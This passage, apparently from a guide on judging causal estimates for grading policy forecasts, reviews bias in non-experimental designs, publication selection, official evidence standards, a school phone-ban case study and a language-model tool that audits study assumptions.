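- an earlier measurement of the outcome, such as last year's test score, used to match people or adjust the estimate
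- a local comparison group, which in education meant pupils or schools in the same district
- many other characteristics, covering at least four areas such as demographics and family income

The table gives their results for the average bias on each type of outcome within a study, which is the level of analysis they prefer. They analysed the data in two ways. One analysis shares information across the eight kinds of study and allows for more sources of variation, while the other treats each kind separately.

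| Features of the study | Spread of bias (SD), pooled analysis | Chance of a bias within 0.10 SD, pooled analysis | Same chance, separate analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.31 | 26% | 10% |
| Many characteristics | 0.22 | 37% | 42% |
| Local group | 0.22 | 38% | 46% |
| Earlier outcome | 0.14 | 55% | 63% |
| Local group, many characteristics | 0.17 | 47% | 21% |
| Earlier outcome, many characteristics | 0.12 | 61% | 99% |
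| Earlier outcome, local group | 0.11 | 64% | 96% |
| All three | 0.10 | 69% | 99% |

An earlier measurement of the outcome helps more than either of the other features alone, and studies with all three do best. Both analyses show this, but they differ sharply on how likely the best studies are to have a small bias. The separate analysis seems too optimistic. For studies with an earlier outcome and many characteristics, it gives a 99% chance of a bias within 0.10 SD, yet the ten estimates in that group ran from −0.10 to 0.49 SD. With so few studies, the model appears to have counted real differences as noise. The pooled figures are a better guide to the bias of a new study, and they imply that even a study with all three features has almost a one in three chance of a bias larger than 0.10 SD.

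None of the eight rows is strictly a difference-in-differences estimate. These studies mostly adjust for the earlier outcome or match people on it, whereas difference-in-differences subtracts it, and the two approaches can give different results. Suppose trainees had an unusually bad year before they enrolled. Matching them with people who earned equally little that year may allow for some of the recovery, while subtraction counts all of the extra recovery as an effect of training. If one group's earnings are instead persistently low, subtraction removes the gap, but matching may pair trainees with people who are only temporarily poor. The table supports comparing nearby groups with known earlier outcomes, but it can't show which approach is better.

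The rows also contain different studies, since 13 of the 39 comparisons contributed to one row and only three contributed to four. Some of the apparent benefit of a feature may therefore be due to differences between the programmes studied.

### The thin evidence on instruments

Waddington and colleagues found three instrumental variables estimates, all from the study of Tongan migration to New Zealand. New Zealand grants permanent residence to a quota of Tongans each year, chosen by lottery. The researchers used the lottery to estimate how much migration raises income, then tried to reproduce that estimate without it.

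One instrument was the number of relatives a person already had in New Zealand, a common choice in migration research. People with more relatives there were more likely to move, but the first-stage F-statistic was only 6. The exclusion restriction was also doubtful, because relatives may help a migrant find a better job. The two estimates with this instrument were off by an average of 0.31 SD, or 47% of the effect, which was worse than comparing migrants with non-migrants without an instrument.

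The other instrument was the distance from a person's home to the office that took applications. It had an F-statistic of 40, and its estimate was within 0.01 SD of the lottery's. The researchers argued that distance should not affect income in other ways, because every village on the main island is within an hour of the capital and belongs to the same labour market. Waddington and colleagues point out that the researchers may have found this argument more convincing after seeing how well the instrument did.

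The Tongan results illustrate the theory well, but they provide almost no evidence of how often published instruments succeed, since a single lucky or unlucky choice of instrument would reverse them. LaLonde provides some indirect evidence. He also tried selection models, which often rely on a variable that, like an instrument, affects whether people enrol but not what they earn. There was no strong reason to prefer one choice of variable over another, and the models produced a "considerable range of imprecise estimates".

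A fair test is harder to arrange for an instrument than for the other designs, because even a valid instrument estimates the effect only on its own compliers. In Tonga, the lottery's compliers are people who would emigrate if they won a visa, and the distance instrument's compliers are people who would emigrate only if they lived near the office. If migration raises the two groups' incomes by different amounts, the estimates should differ. The close match in Tonga could mean that the effects were similar, or that a difference between them happened to cancel a bias.

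### Why the spread of bias matters more than its average

Most of the pooled studies report an average bias close to zero, but a single study can still be biased. If half of all studies using some design are 0.2 SD too high and the other half are 0.2 SD too low, the average bias is zero even though every study is wrong by 0.2 SD. If every study were instead exactly 0.2 SD too high, the average bias would be much worse, but anyone who knew it could subtract 0.2 SD and get the right answer. Knowing the spread of the biases doesn't allow such a correction, so the spread remains as uncertainty about each individual estimate.

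Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026), in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, estimated the effects of American workforce training programmes on earnings. They used income tax records covering 327 million adults between 1999 and 2025, and records of 105,216 trainees. For each trainee, a machine-learning model predicted what a person with the same work history, demographics and neighbourhood would have earned without the programme. This prediction is the "digital twin". The researchers also modelled each person's chance of enrolling and combined the two models to estimate the programmes' effects.

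LaLonde and his successors used trials mainly to test whether such estimates are unbiased. Chetty and colleagues assume that the estimates may be biased, because tax records do not measure motivation, which affects both enrolment and earnings. They use 37 trials, conducted between 2000 and 2019, to estimate how the bias is distributed across programmes. This lets them put a realistic margin of error on the estimate for a programme that has never had a trial. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 5,000 training programmes in the United States have been evaluated in a trial.

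To estimate the spread of bias, researchers have to remove the chance differences between the two sets of estimates. If the errors are independent,

variance of the gaps = variance of the bias + sampling variance of the trial + sampling variance of the other estimate

In an invented example, the gaps between trials and other estimates have a standard deviation of 0.12 SD, the trials have standard errors of 0.08 SD and the other estimates have standard errors of 0.04 SD. The standard deviation of the bias is then √(0.12² − 0.08² − 0.04²), or 0.08 SD. A researcher who ignored the sampling error in both sets of estimates would put it at 0.12 SD and trust the method too little. When both estimates share a treated group, their errors are correlated, and the formula must also account for that correlation.

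Chetty and colleagues report that their estimates closely match the trials, with a root mean squared error (which combines the average bias with the spread of the errors) comparable to that of the trials themselves. This error was 60% lower than with the simpler statistical models of earlier research, because the tax records cover far more people in more detail. If that holds up, a digital-twin estimate of a training programme could be about as good a reference answer as a typical trial of one. Chetty leads an organisation that uses these methods to choose training programmes to invest in, which is a reason for other teams to repeat the work.

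The result applies to earnings after American training programmes, where people enrol individually and millions of similar people do not. It can't be carried over to a state's minimum wage, because a large enough rise affects every low-paid worker in the state, so the untreated people with similar histories all live elsewhere. An examiner can still use the general approach, which is to add the spread of bias found for a design to the standard error of a study that uses it, as the later section on scoring explains.

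### How well the results apply to other studies

Education accounts for 24 of the 39 comparisons that Zurovac and colleagues pooled, and last year's test score is an unusually good predictor of this year's. In the development studies, gaps between trials and other estimates were 0.14 SD larger for income than for education (95% interval 0.02 to 0.27), after allowing for the design and other features. The chances in the table above are therefore probably too favourable for forecasts about wages or household income.

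The counts also overstate the number of independent tests. The 39 comparisons use 25 sets of trial data. The 173 regression discontinuity estimates in the development review come from four studies of three programmes, two of which gave cash to poor families in Latin America. Many of those estimates are variations on the same analysis, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 173 separate studies would be.

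The studies in these comparisons may be better than the average published study. A researcher who runs a regression discontinuity without a trial to check it against may favour the window that gives a striking result. Chaplin and colleagues suspect this is much less likely when there is a trial, and they say their results do not address the problem. But flaws in some comparisons make the designs look worse than they are. In the development studies, the gaps were 0.07 SD larger in comparisons at high risk of bias, such as those where many families had dropped out of the trial.

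The most serious limit is that a within-study comparison needs a trial, and governments randomise training, scholarships and cash transfers far more readily than laws. The comparisons therefore provide little evidence about the problems in the New Jersey study, such as an economic shock that hits one state and not its neighbour. An examiner who uses a spread of 0.10 or 0.14 SD from the table for a study of one state's law should treat it as a minimum.

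## Reanalyses of published estimates

An examiner usually has to take reference answers from published studies, and journals do not publish a random sample of the estimates researchers produce. Several teams have therefore reanalysed dozens of published studies at a time.

### How selection on significance exaggerates effects

Suppose researchers study 200 policies, and each estimate has a standard error of 0.05 SD. Half of the policies have no effect, and the other half have a true effect of 0.10 SD. An estimate is statistically significant if it is more than 0.098 SD from zero. About 52 of the 100 estimates for policies that work will be significant, and about 5 of the 100 for policies with no effect will be significant by chance. Suppose journals then publish every significant result and one in five of the others.

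| | All 200 studies | Published studies |
|---|---|---|
| Significant results | 57 | 57 |
| Results that are not significant | 143 | 29 |
| Share that a test of direction would label "none" | 72% | 34% |
| Average estimate for the policies that work | 0.10 SD | 0.13 SD |

Each study is unbiased on its own. The exaggeration arises because an estimate is more likely to pass the threshold when chance has pushed it up. Among the policies that work, the significant estimates average 0.14 SD, so a forecaster who correctly predicted 0.10 SD every time would look too pessimistic.

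The problem is worst in small studies. With a standard error of 0.10 SD, only about 17 of the 100 effective policies would produce a significant result, and those estimates would average about 0.25 SD, two and a half times the true effect. If the standard error were 0.03 SD instead, 92 would be significant and their average would be close to the true effect.

### Bunching just above the threshold

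Selection leaves traces in published results, although nobody can count the unpublished ones. Dividing a published estimate by its standard error gives a test statistic, which is significant if it exceeds 1.96. The caliper test compares the number of test statistics just above 1.96 with the number just below it. Without selection, the two numbers should be about equal.

Stommes, Aronow and Sävje (2021), in *On the reliability of published findings using the regression discontinuity design*, applied this test to the main results of 45 political science studies. Within 10% of the threshold, nine results were above it and three below. If each result were equally likely to land on either side, nine or more of the 12 would land above about 7% of the time. Within 20% of the threshold, 14 results were above it and five below, and 14 or more of the 19 would land above by chance about 3% of the time.

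An excess of results just above the significance threshold can arise because journals reject results that just miss it, because researchers don't submit those results, or because researchers try different analyses until one crosses the threshold (p-hacking). The caliper test can't distinguish between these causes.

*Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020) used several methods to look for p-hacking and selective publication in more than 21,000 hypothesis tests from 25 leading economics journals. Instrumental variables studies showed the most, difference-in-differences studies also showed a good deal, and regression discontinuity studies and randomised trials showed much less. The paper found no evidence that the problem differed between the five most prestigious journals and the rest, that revisions requested by journals reduced it, or that it was declining over time.

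The result for difference-in-differences was fragile. Investigators usually have to calculate test statistics from the rounded figures in published tables. An estimate printed as 0.02 with a standard error of 0.01 appears to have a test statistic of exactly 2, just above the 5% significance threshold, although the unrounded value could be anywhere from 1 to 5. Kranz and Pütz (2022), in a comment also titled *Methods Matter*, corrected for this, and the bunching at the 5% threshold disappeared for difference-in-differences but remained for instruments. In their reply, Brodeur, Cook and Heyes accepted that this had been their "shakiest finding", and noted that bunching for difference-in-differences was now larger at the more lenient 10% threshold. The evidence of bunching is therefore solid for instruments but depends on the threshold for difference-in-differences.

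A critic quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Which economic methods are in practice statistically more honest than others?* (2020) argued that more bunching does not make a literature less trustworthy. The critic has a point, because bunching measures how often results cross a significance threshold, not how wrong they are. If a researcher nudges a test statistic from 1.9 to 2.0 without changing the standard error, the estimate grows by only about 5%. An instrument that directly affects the outcome could double the estimate without causing any bunching. Measuring the errors requires getting the data and redoing the analysis.

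### Instruments that give suspiciously large effects

In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) looked for every instrumental variable article in three leading political science journals from 2010 to 2022. They found 114 but could reproduce a main result in only 67, mostly because the data for the others were missing or incomplete. The 67 articles contained 70 designs. The instrument came from a randomised experiment in 12 of these, and from something like geography, weather, history or an administrative rule in the other 58.

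Lal and colleagues kept each published estimate but recalculated its uncertainty. They used the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the original data and recomputes the estimate. This shows how much the estimate depends on a few unusual observations. The economist Alwyn Young had recommended the bootstrap after finding that instrumental variables estimates are unusually sensitive to such observations and that conventional tests understate the estimates' uncertainty. Lal and colleagues also used the two methods for weak instruments described earlier, Anderson–Rubin and tF.

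| Method | Designs with no significant effect |
|---|---|
| As published | 7 of 70 |
| Anderson–Rubin | 12 of 70 |
| Bootstrap, based on test statistics | 13 of 70 |
| Bootstrap, based on estimates | 19 of 70 |
| tF (designs with a single instrument) | 19 of 54 |

The tF figure is less bad than it looks, because only seven of those 19 designs had been significant by the usual test with suitable standard errors. With any of these methods, most published results keep the same label in a test of direction.

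The sizes of the estimates are more worrying. In 68 of the 70 designs, the instrumental variables estimate was further from zero than the estimate from an ordinary regression on the same data. The median ratio between the two was 3.4, and in 24 designs the instrumental variables estimate was at least five times as large. This is odd, because researchers usually use an instrument when they fear that ordinary regression overstates an effect, and only 21% of the studies argued that it understated the effect.

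Lal and colleagues attribute the gap between the two estimates mainly to instruments that are related to the outcome other than through the treatment. Weak instruments magnify the resulting bias, and the data fit this account. Among the 58 observational designs, the gap was largest where the instrument was weakest. The experimental designs showed no clear pattern, though there were only 12 of them.

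Selection on significance could also explain much of the gap. In the median design, the instrumental variables estimate had a standard error 3.8 times that of the ordinary regression. Suppose the true effect is 0.10 SD and ordinary regression estimates it correctly, with a standard error of 0.03. The instrumental variables estimate then has a standard error of about 0.11 and must exceed 0.22 SD to be significant. Significant estimates average about 0.28 SD, nearly three times the true effect, even if the instrument is perfect. Ratios above ten between the instrumental variables and ordinary estimates are harder to explain this way unless the ordinary estimate is close to zero. Twelve of the observational designs and none of the experimental ones had such ratios.

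Another possible explanation is that compliers respond more strongly than other people, which 30% of the studies suggested. Lal and colleagues calculated that this could account for the whole gap only if effects varied between people by an implausible amount.

Published estimates from observational instruments are probably too large on average, whichever explanation is right. An examiner therefore has little reason to mark down a forecast that has the same sign as such an estimate but is half the size.

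### Discontinuity studies with too little data

Regression discontinuity did well in the economics journals and in the comparisons with trials, but the bunching that Stommes and colleagues found suggests a problem in political science. The bunching was concentrated in studies that let software choose the window around the cutoff. In those studies, between six and ten results fell just above the significance threshold, depending on how wide a range one counts, and only one fell just below. Stommes and colleagues had at first suspected that researchers were choosing whichever window gave a significant result, but studies that chose the window by hand showed almost no imbalance. This may be because readers expect researchers who choose by hand to report several windows, which makes it harder to hide an insignificant result.

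Stommes and colleagues obtained data for 36 of the 45 studies and reanalysed 39 estimates from the 25 studies that had not already used the current standard software for bias correction. With the correction, the estimates did not shift systematically in either direction, but their standard errors grew and the test statistics moved clearly towards zero. Some of the original studies had fitted a curve to all the data, which made their results look more precise than they were, and many had ignored the bias from curvature.

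They also asked how large an effect each study could have detected. By convention, a study has adequate power if it has an 80% chance of finding a significant result, which requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times the standard error.

| True effect | All analyses with 80% power | Election data | Other data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 SD | 15% | 8% | 35% |
| 0.2 SD | 22% | 13% | 42% |
| 0.5 SD | 56% | 46% | 80% |
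| 0.8 SD | 70% | 66% | 80% |

The 22% in the second row implies that nearly four in five analyses had a standard error above 0.07 SD. In 44% of them it was above 0.18 SD. As the invented example showed, standard errors this large can inflate significant estimates several times over when the true effects are modest. The less precise studies in the sample also tended to report larger effects. Selection would produce this pattern, because a study with a larger standard error needs a larger estimate to be significant.

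The contrast with economics probably has a lot to do with how much data is available. About 70% of the political science studies used elections, and researchers can't increase the number of elections. There have been only around 200 contemporary races for American governor, for example, and most were not close. Economists more often have administrative records on large numbers of people. An examiner should therefore check how many observations lie near the cutoff before using a discontinuity estimate as a reference answer, and not rely on the design's good reputation.

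### Panel studies that depend on parallel trends

Chiu, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Panel Analysis under Parallel Trends*, similarly reanalyzed studies that follow places or people over time. They found 64 articles from 2017 to 2023, in the same three political science journals, that used two-way fixed effects regressions, and could reproduce 49 of them. All but one of the 49 had reported a significant effect, so a test of direction built from these articles would contain almost no cases of "no change".

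Chiu and colleagues' main alternative was an imputation estimator. It uses only untreated observations to estimate the lasting differences between places and the changes common to all of them, then predicts what each treated place would have looked like without the policy. For the 42 studies with enough data from before the policy, they also applied a version of Rambachan and Roth's bounds.

| Analysis | Studies with no significant effect |
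|---|---|
| As published | 1 of 49 |
| Imputation | 12 of 49 |
| Imputation, minus the gap seen just before the policy | 21 of 42 |
| The same, if the gap can also change by up to half its largest earlier change in each period | 34 of 42 |

The problem with staggered adoption was fairly mild. The imputation estimate always had the same sign as the published one, and the typical ratio between them was close to 1. This supports the view of Abadie and colleagues that the problem seldom invalidates a study. But individual imputation estimates ranged from a quarter of the published figure to more than double it, so the correction matters more for grading forecasts of an effect's size than forecasts of its direction alone. In one of the 11 studies that Chiu and colleagues could analyse with a wider set of new methods, one method gave a significant effect in the opposite direction.

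The alarming result in the last row of the table mostly reflects noisy data. Chiu and colleagues found strong signs of diverging trends in only about six of the 49 studies. Most of the others failed the stricter test because they couldn't show precisely enough that trends had been close to parallel, and a small study with perfectly parallel trends could fail for the same reason. One study that passed found that when an Asian American candidate runs for Congress, the share of contributions from Asian donors rises by about 13 percentage points. That conclusion would hold unless trends diverged after the candidate entered by about 2.5 times as much as they ever had before.

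An examiner should not relabel the 34 studies "none" on this evidence, because that would treat ignorance as proof that a policy does nothing. Leaving them out of a test of direction would be better. The eight that passed are a much firmer basis for such a test, although they provide very few questions.

All three reanalyses cover the same political science journals, and only the articles whose data were available and whose results the teams could reproduce. Their results may not describe economics well, as the discontinuity studies show. The reanalyses also keep the original researchers' questions and most of their data choices.

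### When many teams analyse the same data

A published study reflects one team's choices, and another competent team might have made different ones. *The Sources of Researcher Variation in Economics* (Huntington-Klein and Portner, 2025) measured how much this matters by having 146 research teams answer the same question three times. The teams estimated the effect of Deferred Action for Childhood Arrivals (DACA) on the chance that eligible people worked full-time. DACA is an American programme that lets some immigrants who arrived illegally as children stay and work. All the teams drew on the same underlying survey data, according to the World Bank's summary, *Same data, same research design*.

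In the first round the teams had a fairly free hand. In the second they had to use a shared research design, and in the third they also received data that the organisers had already cleaned. The spread of answers, measured by the range that contains the middle half of them, was:

| Round | Range containing the middle half of the estimates |
|---|---|
| Few constraints | 3.1 percentage points |
| Shared research design | 4.0 points |
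| Shared design and cleaned data | 2.4 points |

Prescribing the design did not bring the teams' estimates closer together, partly because some teams did not follow the instructions exactly. Giving them cleaned data did help. Arguments about identifying assumptions rarely cover which survey respondents are eligible or which records to drop, but these decisions can change an estimate by as much as the choice of method.

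The middle half of the first-round answers spanned 3.1 percentage points, which would imply a standard deviation of about 2.3 points if the answers were normally distributed. For an outcome that half of people experience, 2.3 points is about 0.05 of the outcome's standard deviation. The true spread was larger because there were also substantial outliers. A single team's standard error does not include this variation between teams.

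Some of the spread in such experiments may come from ambiguity in the question. In an earlier exercise, 29 teams used the same data to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, and their answers differed widely. Auspurg and Brüderl (2021) reanalysed the data in *Has the Credibility of the Social Sciences Been Credibly Destroyed?* and concluded that the teams had interpreted the question differently. The results stayed within a narrow range once Auspurg and Brüderl defined the quantity of interest precisely. This is encouraging for an examiner, who can specify the estimand in advance, but the DACA experiment suggests that the specification must also cover who belongs in the sample and how to define the outcome.

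### The dispute over researchers' politics

In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) examined whether analysts' politics influence how they use this freedom, drawing on another experiment with many teams. The 158 researchers, in 71 teams, all used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social programmes. Before starting, they said whether they thought immigration laws should be tougher or more relaxed. The teams produced 1,253 estimates, ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive.

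On average, teams that favoured immigration estimated an effect of 0.014, and teams that opposed it estimated −0.019. This small gap of 0.033 grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031) once Borjas and Breznau adjusted for the teams' size, experience and academic disciplines. They traced about two thirds of the difference to five research design choices. They also found that other participants, who reviewed the designs without knowing whose they were, gave lower marks to teams at either political extreme than to moderate ones.

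The link between politics and results depended mostly on the adjustment for disciplines, which critics disputed. Auspurg and Brüderl (2026), in *Fragile Evidence for an Ideological Bias in the Production of Research Findings*, reported that Borjas and Breznau's coding of the disciplines effectively excluded 80 estimates from four teams, all of which contradicted the hypothesis. This can happen when a regression gives every combination of disciplines its own constant. If only one team has a given combination, the constant absorbs that team's average, and the team no longer affects the estimated link. When Auspurg and Brüderl changed the coding, the link was no longer significant. They tried 84 models and found a significant link only in the published one and two close variants, according to Stats and Society's *No evidence of ideological bias in immigration research*.

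Borjas and Breznau (2026), in *A Lack of Robustness in Robustness Checking from Auspurg and Brüderl*, replied that the claim of a coding error was "simply false" and that nothing in the critique called for a correction. But whether the coding was an error or a choice, a finding that depends on how the analysis treats four of the 71 teams is weak evidence. One reader of the Stats and Society post also questioned whether supporters of immigration would want a positive estimate. Some libertarians, for example, favour immigration partly because they hope it will reduce support for social programmes.

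The experiment therefore doesn't settle whether politics shapes estimates. Few of the teams opposed immigration, and a moderate bias could easily have gone undetected. An examiner has no good basis for adjusting a reference answer according to its authors' politics.

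## Official evidence standards and which studies they admit

An examiner who needs reference answers for fifty policies can't reanalyse fifty studies. Public bodies that review policy research have the same problem, and some publish rules for deciding which studies to rely on.

### Three grading systems

The What Works Clearinghouse (2022), part of the US Department of Education, grades studies of education programmes under version 5.0 of its handbook. A finding can meet its standards without reservations, meet them with reservations, or fail. Randomised trials and regression discontinuity studies can earn the top grade because a known procedure decides who gets the programme. Single-case studies, in which researchers choose when each of a few pupils gets a programme and track the changes, can also earn it. Difference-in-differences studies can at best meet the standards with reservations.

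To earn it, they must also show that the two groups were similar before the programme, normally on an earlier measurement of the outcome:

| Gap between the groups beforehand | Result |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 SD | pass |
| Above 0.05 and up to 0.25 SD | pass if the analysis adjusts for the gap |
| Above 0.25 SD | fail |

The Clearinghouse also fails any study where one group is a single teacher, school or district, because nobody could separate the programme's effect from that of anything else that happened there.

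*The Maryland Scientific Methods Scale (SMS)*, from the British What Works Centre for Local Economic Growth, ranks studies from 1 to 5. Simple comparisons without control variables get 1, and comparisons with adequate controls get 2. Difference-in-differences gets 3, instrumental variables and regression discontinuity get 4, and randomised trials get 5. The centre shortlists only studies that could score at least 3. Its version is slightly stricter than the original Maryland scale.

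The centre's *Quick-scoring guide for the Maryland Scientific Method Scale* adds a second score for how well the researchers carried out the design. A trial starts at "5, 5" and drops to "5, 3" if it has two or more severe problems, such as failed randomisation and heavy dropout. A difference-in-differences study gets "3, 3" if the comparison group would have followed the same trend and the policy has a known start date, and "3, 2" otherwise.

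ROBINS-I, a tool that many reviewers use to judge the risk of bias in non-randomised studies, does not rank designs. Sterne, Mathur and colleagues (2025), in *The Risk Of Bias In Non-randomized Studies*, set out the current text of version 2, which the developers announced on the ROBINS-I website as a revised draft. A reviewer works through four steps:

1. Choose one numerical result from the study.
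2. Describe the "target trial", a hypothetical randomised trial that would measure the same effect.
3. Answer questions about six sources of bias: confounding, misclassifying who got the intervention, selecting participants, missing data, measuring the outcome, and selective reporting.
4. Use an algorithm to turn the answers into a low, moderate, serious or critical risk of bias, or override it and explain why.

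Under the newer version of ROBINS-I, reviewers should generally exclude a result at critical risk of bias. Even the best grade for confounding includes the words "except for concerns about uncontrolled confounding". The developers wrote this version for follow-up studies, which track people who did and did not get an intervention, so it fits difference-in-differences better than regression discontinuity or instrumental variables. Fenton Villar and Waddington (2019), in *Within study comparisons and risk of bias in international development*, concluded that no existing tool fully covered designs such as regression discontinuity, and adapted the earlier version of ROBINS-I for that design.

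### Where the rankings disagree

| Design | Clearinghouse, best grade | Maryland scale, best score |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | without reservations | 5 |
| Regression discontinuity | without reservations | 4 |
| Instrument based on a lottery | without reservations | 4 |
| Any other instrument, except a cutoff | not eligible | 4 |
| Difference-in-differences | with reservations | 3 |

The standards differ most on instruments such as weather, distance or political seniority. The Clearinghouse accepts an instrumental variables estimate only if the instrument is random assignment to the programme, or a cutoff in a fuzzy discontinuity study. Under the Maryland scale, reviewers can accept any instrument they find valid, and the estimate then ranks above difference-in-differences. If they find the instrument invalid, the study gets the score of whatever method remains. Feyrer and Sacerdote's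 comparison of states used the seniority of congressional delegations as an instrument, so its score would depend on whether the reviewer believed that seniority affected jobs only through stimulus money, which no data can confirm. If the reviewer did, the study would score 4, the second-highest level. If not, it would score 2, which is below the centre's cut-off.

The evidence supports the Clearinghouse on this point. In the reanalysis by Lal and colleagues, implausibly large estimates were common among instruments not based on a lottery. The comparisons with trials include too few instruments to justify ranking instrumental variables estimates above difference-in-differences.

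The Clearinghouse's test of instrument strength is harder to defend. It requires a first-stage F-statistic of at least 16.38 with one instrument. Angrist's draft-lottery estimate for white men born in 1950, with an F of about 15.8, would narrowly fail. Such a cut-off is unnecessary when a study uses an Anderson–Rubin interval, and it can increase the bias among the studies that pass.

The comparisons with trials support the Clearinghouse's high grade for regression discontinuity, but only with respect to bias. The Clearinghouse sets no minimum sample size for reviewing a study, and the quick-scoring guide lists no condition about precision. A discontinuity study of 60 close elections could therefore satisfy the rules about bias and still be too imprecise to judge a forecast against.

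The two systems also treat the New Jersey minimum-wage study differently. The Clearinghouse would exclude it if its rule about single units applied to states, because the study has only one state in each group. The Maryland scale could give it "3, 3". The stricter rule is better here, given how far employment in the two states diverged in 1996–97.

The Clearinghouse's limit on baseline differences between groups also has some support. Studies that used an earlier measurement of the outcome did best in the comparisons by Zurovac and colleagues, and the limit would have excluded LaLonde's survey groups, who had earned far more than the trainees. But the limit applies to levels, and difference-in-differences depends on trends. Two groups of schools that were 0.3 SD apart would fail even if their scores had moved in parallel for ten years, and groups with different trends would pass this check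 if their scores were equal last year.

### Judging the design or the execution

Ranking studies by design is quick, and two examiners will usually agree on which design a study used. It also limits favouritism, since an examiner who judges execution can nearly always find a flaw in a study that contradicts a favoured forecaster. The Clearinghouse used to give review teams discretion to adapt some standards to their topic, but ended this in version 5.0 because the same study sometimes received different ratings.

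The argument for judging execution is that studies with the same design vary widely in quality. The two instruments in the study of Tongan migration would get the same label, yet only one produced an estimate close to the lottery's result. Selective reporting also varies between studies of the same design. ROBINS-I covers it directly, while the Clearinghouse leaves preregistration (publishing the analysis plan in advance) to a separate set of principles.

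An examiner should admit studies based on how well they were executed rather than which design they used, though the design determines which assumption to check. To limit favouritism, the examiner can write down the checks in advance and decide which studies to admit before seeing any forecasts.

### A procedure for admitting one study

1. **Fix the estimand.** Write down the policy, the alternative to it, the people, the outcome, the period and the unit.
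2. **Check the design's own assumption.** For difference-in-differences, find out why some places adopted the policy and how closely the groups had moved together. For a discontinuity, find out who sets the score and what else changes at the cutoff. For an instrument without a lottery, work out how large a direct effect would explain the result.
3. **Record the standard error.** Take it from the same analysis as the estimate, and note the version of the paper.
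4. **Look for a second estimate.** One from another design is best, because it is less likely to share the same bias.
5. **Decide what the study can mark.** It may be good enough to grade the size of an effect, only its direction, or neither. Leave the item out if the assumption visibly fails, if good estimates conflict on the very point in question, or if the study is too imprecise to separate plausible forecasts.

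*The Effects of School Phone Bans* (Allcott, Baron and colleagues, 2026) is a good test case. It compares American schools that made pupils lock their phones in magnetic pouches for the whole day with similar schools that never adopted the pouches. Because the schools adopted them at different times, the study uses Callaway and Sant'Anna's version of difference-in-differences.

"The effect of phone bans" is too vague an estimand because most of the schools that adopted pouches already had weaker rules, such as keeping phones out of sight, and so did many comparison schools. The study therefore estimates the effect of moving from weaker rules to pouches on test scores in middle and high schools over the first three years. Pupils' age and the period both matter. Test scores rose by about 0.024 SD in high schools and fell by about half as much in middle schools. Pupils' well-being fell by about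 0.2 SD in the first year but was 0.16 SD higher by the second year after that.

The study does well on the parallel trends assumption. Test scores in the two groups had followed similar paths before adoption, and the researchers had published their analysis plan in advance. The main results also held when they kept only comparison schools that reported no recent change in phone policy, though the estimates were less precise. An examiner should still ask whether schools tended to adopt pouches alongside other reforms, such as a new head teacher's discipline policy. The examiner should leave out pupils' attention in class, because there was some evidence that earlier trends in that outcome had differed.

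The average effect on test scores was close to zero, and the researchers could rule out a gain larger than about 0.008 SD. If the estimate was almost exactly zero, the standard error was about 0.004 SD. The data were school averages, and the researchers converted the results to the scale of individual pupils' scores. If a fifth of the variance in pupils' scores lies between schools, 0.008 SD on the pupil scale is 0.018 SD on the school scale, so a forecaster who used the wrong scale would be off by a factor of more than two.

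Burland, Carminucci and colleagues (2026) give a second estimate in *Phone-Free Schools and Achievement Growth*, which followed 3.3 million pupils in 4,600 schools. They found that pouches raised pupils' progress during the school year by about 0.01 SD, and the gain seemed to continue after the first year. *Three studies in a row show teeny-tiny or zero academic gains* (Barshay, 2026) gives the combined figure for maths and reading as 0.0087 SD.

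The two results may conflict, even though they look almost identical. If a gain of 0.0087 SD a year accumulated, pupils would be 0.026 SD ahead after three years and 0.017 SD ahead on average over the period. That average is about twice the largest gain that Allcott and colleagues consider compatible with their data. The conflict would be smaller if pupils lost some of the gain over the summer, or if most of the data came from schools in their first year with pouches. The second study is also weaker confirmation than its size suggests, because both teams compared pouch schools with other schools before and after adoption. Both estimates would therefore be wrong if schools tended to introduce pouches alongside other reforms.

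In a third study, *The Impact of Cellphone Bans in Schools on Student Outcomes*, Figlio and Özek (2025) examined a large Florida district that made all its pupils put their phones away. Because there were no untreated schools, they compared schools where pupils had used phones heavily with schools where they had used them less. Scores rose by 0.6 percentiles more in the heavy-use schools, or about 0.015 SD for a pupil in the middle of the distribution. Unlike the estimates in the other two studies, this is the difference between the ban's effects in the two groups of schools, and Figlio and Özek think it probably understates the full effect.

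An examiner could reasonably reach these decisions:

| Question | Decision |
|---|---|
| Do pouches reduce phone use at school? | Admit, with the answer "decrease" |
| By how much do pouches change test scores? | Admit, but only to mark down forecasts of a large effect |
| Do pouches raise, lower or not change test scores? | Leave out: the best estimates point to "no change" and "increase" |
| Do pouches improve attention in class? | Leave out: earlier trends may have differed |
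| Did the state bans of 2025–26 raise test scores? | Leave out: earlier trends differed, as Burland and colleagues warn |

A forecast gain of 0.1 SD in test scores is large here. Biases of that size are common even in good education studies, so the examiner can't rely on the small standard error alone. But a hidden bias of 0.1 SD would require something else to lower scores at pouch schools by that much just after adoption, when those scores had previously followed the same trend as scores at the other schools. It would also have to have gone undetected in two large studies.

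The examiner should also avoid asking whether pouches "meaningfully" improve learning, because people who accept the same number disagree about whether it matters. Barshay calls the gain "teeny-tiny", while Thomas Kane, the lead researcher on the second study, argues it is good value for a pouch that costs about $25.

### Using language models to audit assumptions

Checking assumptions takes expert time, and researchers have begun to automate it. In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) built ARGUS, which checks difference-in-differences studies against eleven requirements, including parallel trends, no anticipation and suitable standard errors. For each requirement, ARGUS searches the paper for relevant passages, and a language model rates the risk as low if the evidence is sufficient, medium if it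 is partial, and high if it is missing or flawed. It gives no rating if the search finds nothing relevant, and it does not judge whether the study's estimate is correct.

To test it, the researchers wrote a short, sound study of an invented environmental policy and planted one flaw at a time:

| Method | Flaws found, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2 (18%) |
| ARGUS | 8 (73%) |
| One request to the model about the whole paper | 9 (82%) |
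| A separate request for each requirement, with the whole paper | 11 (100%) |

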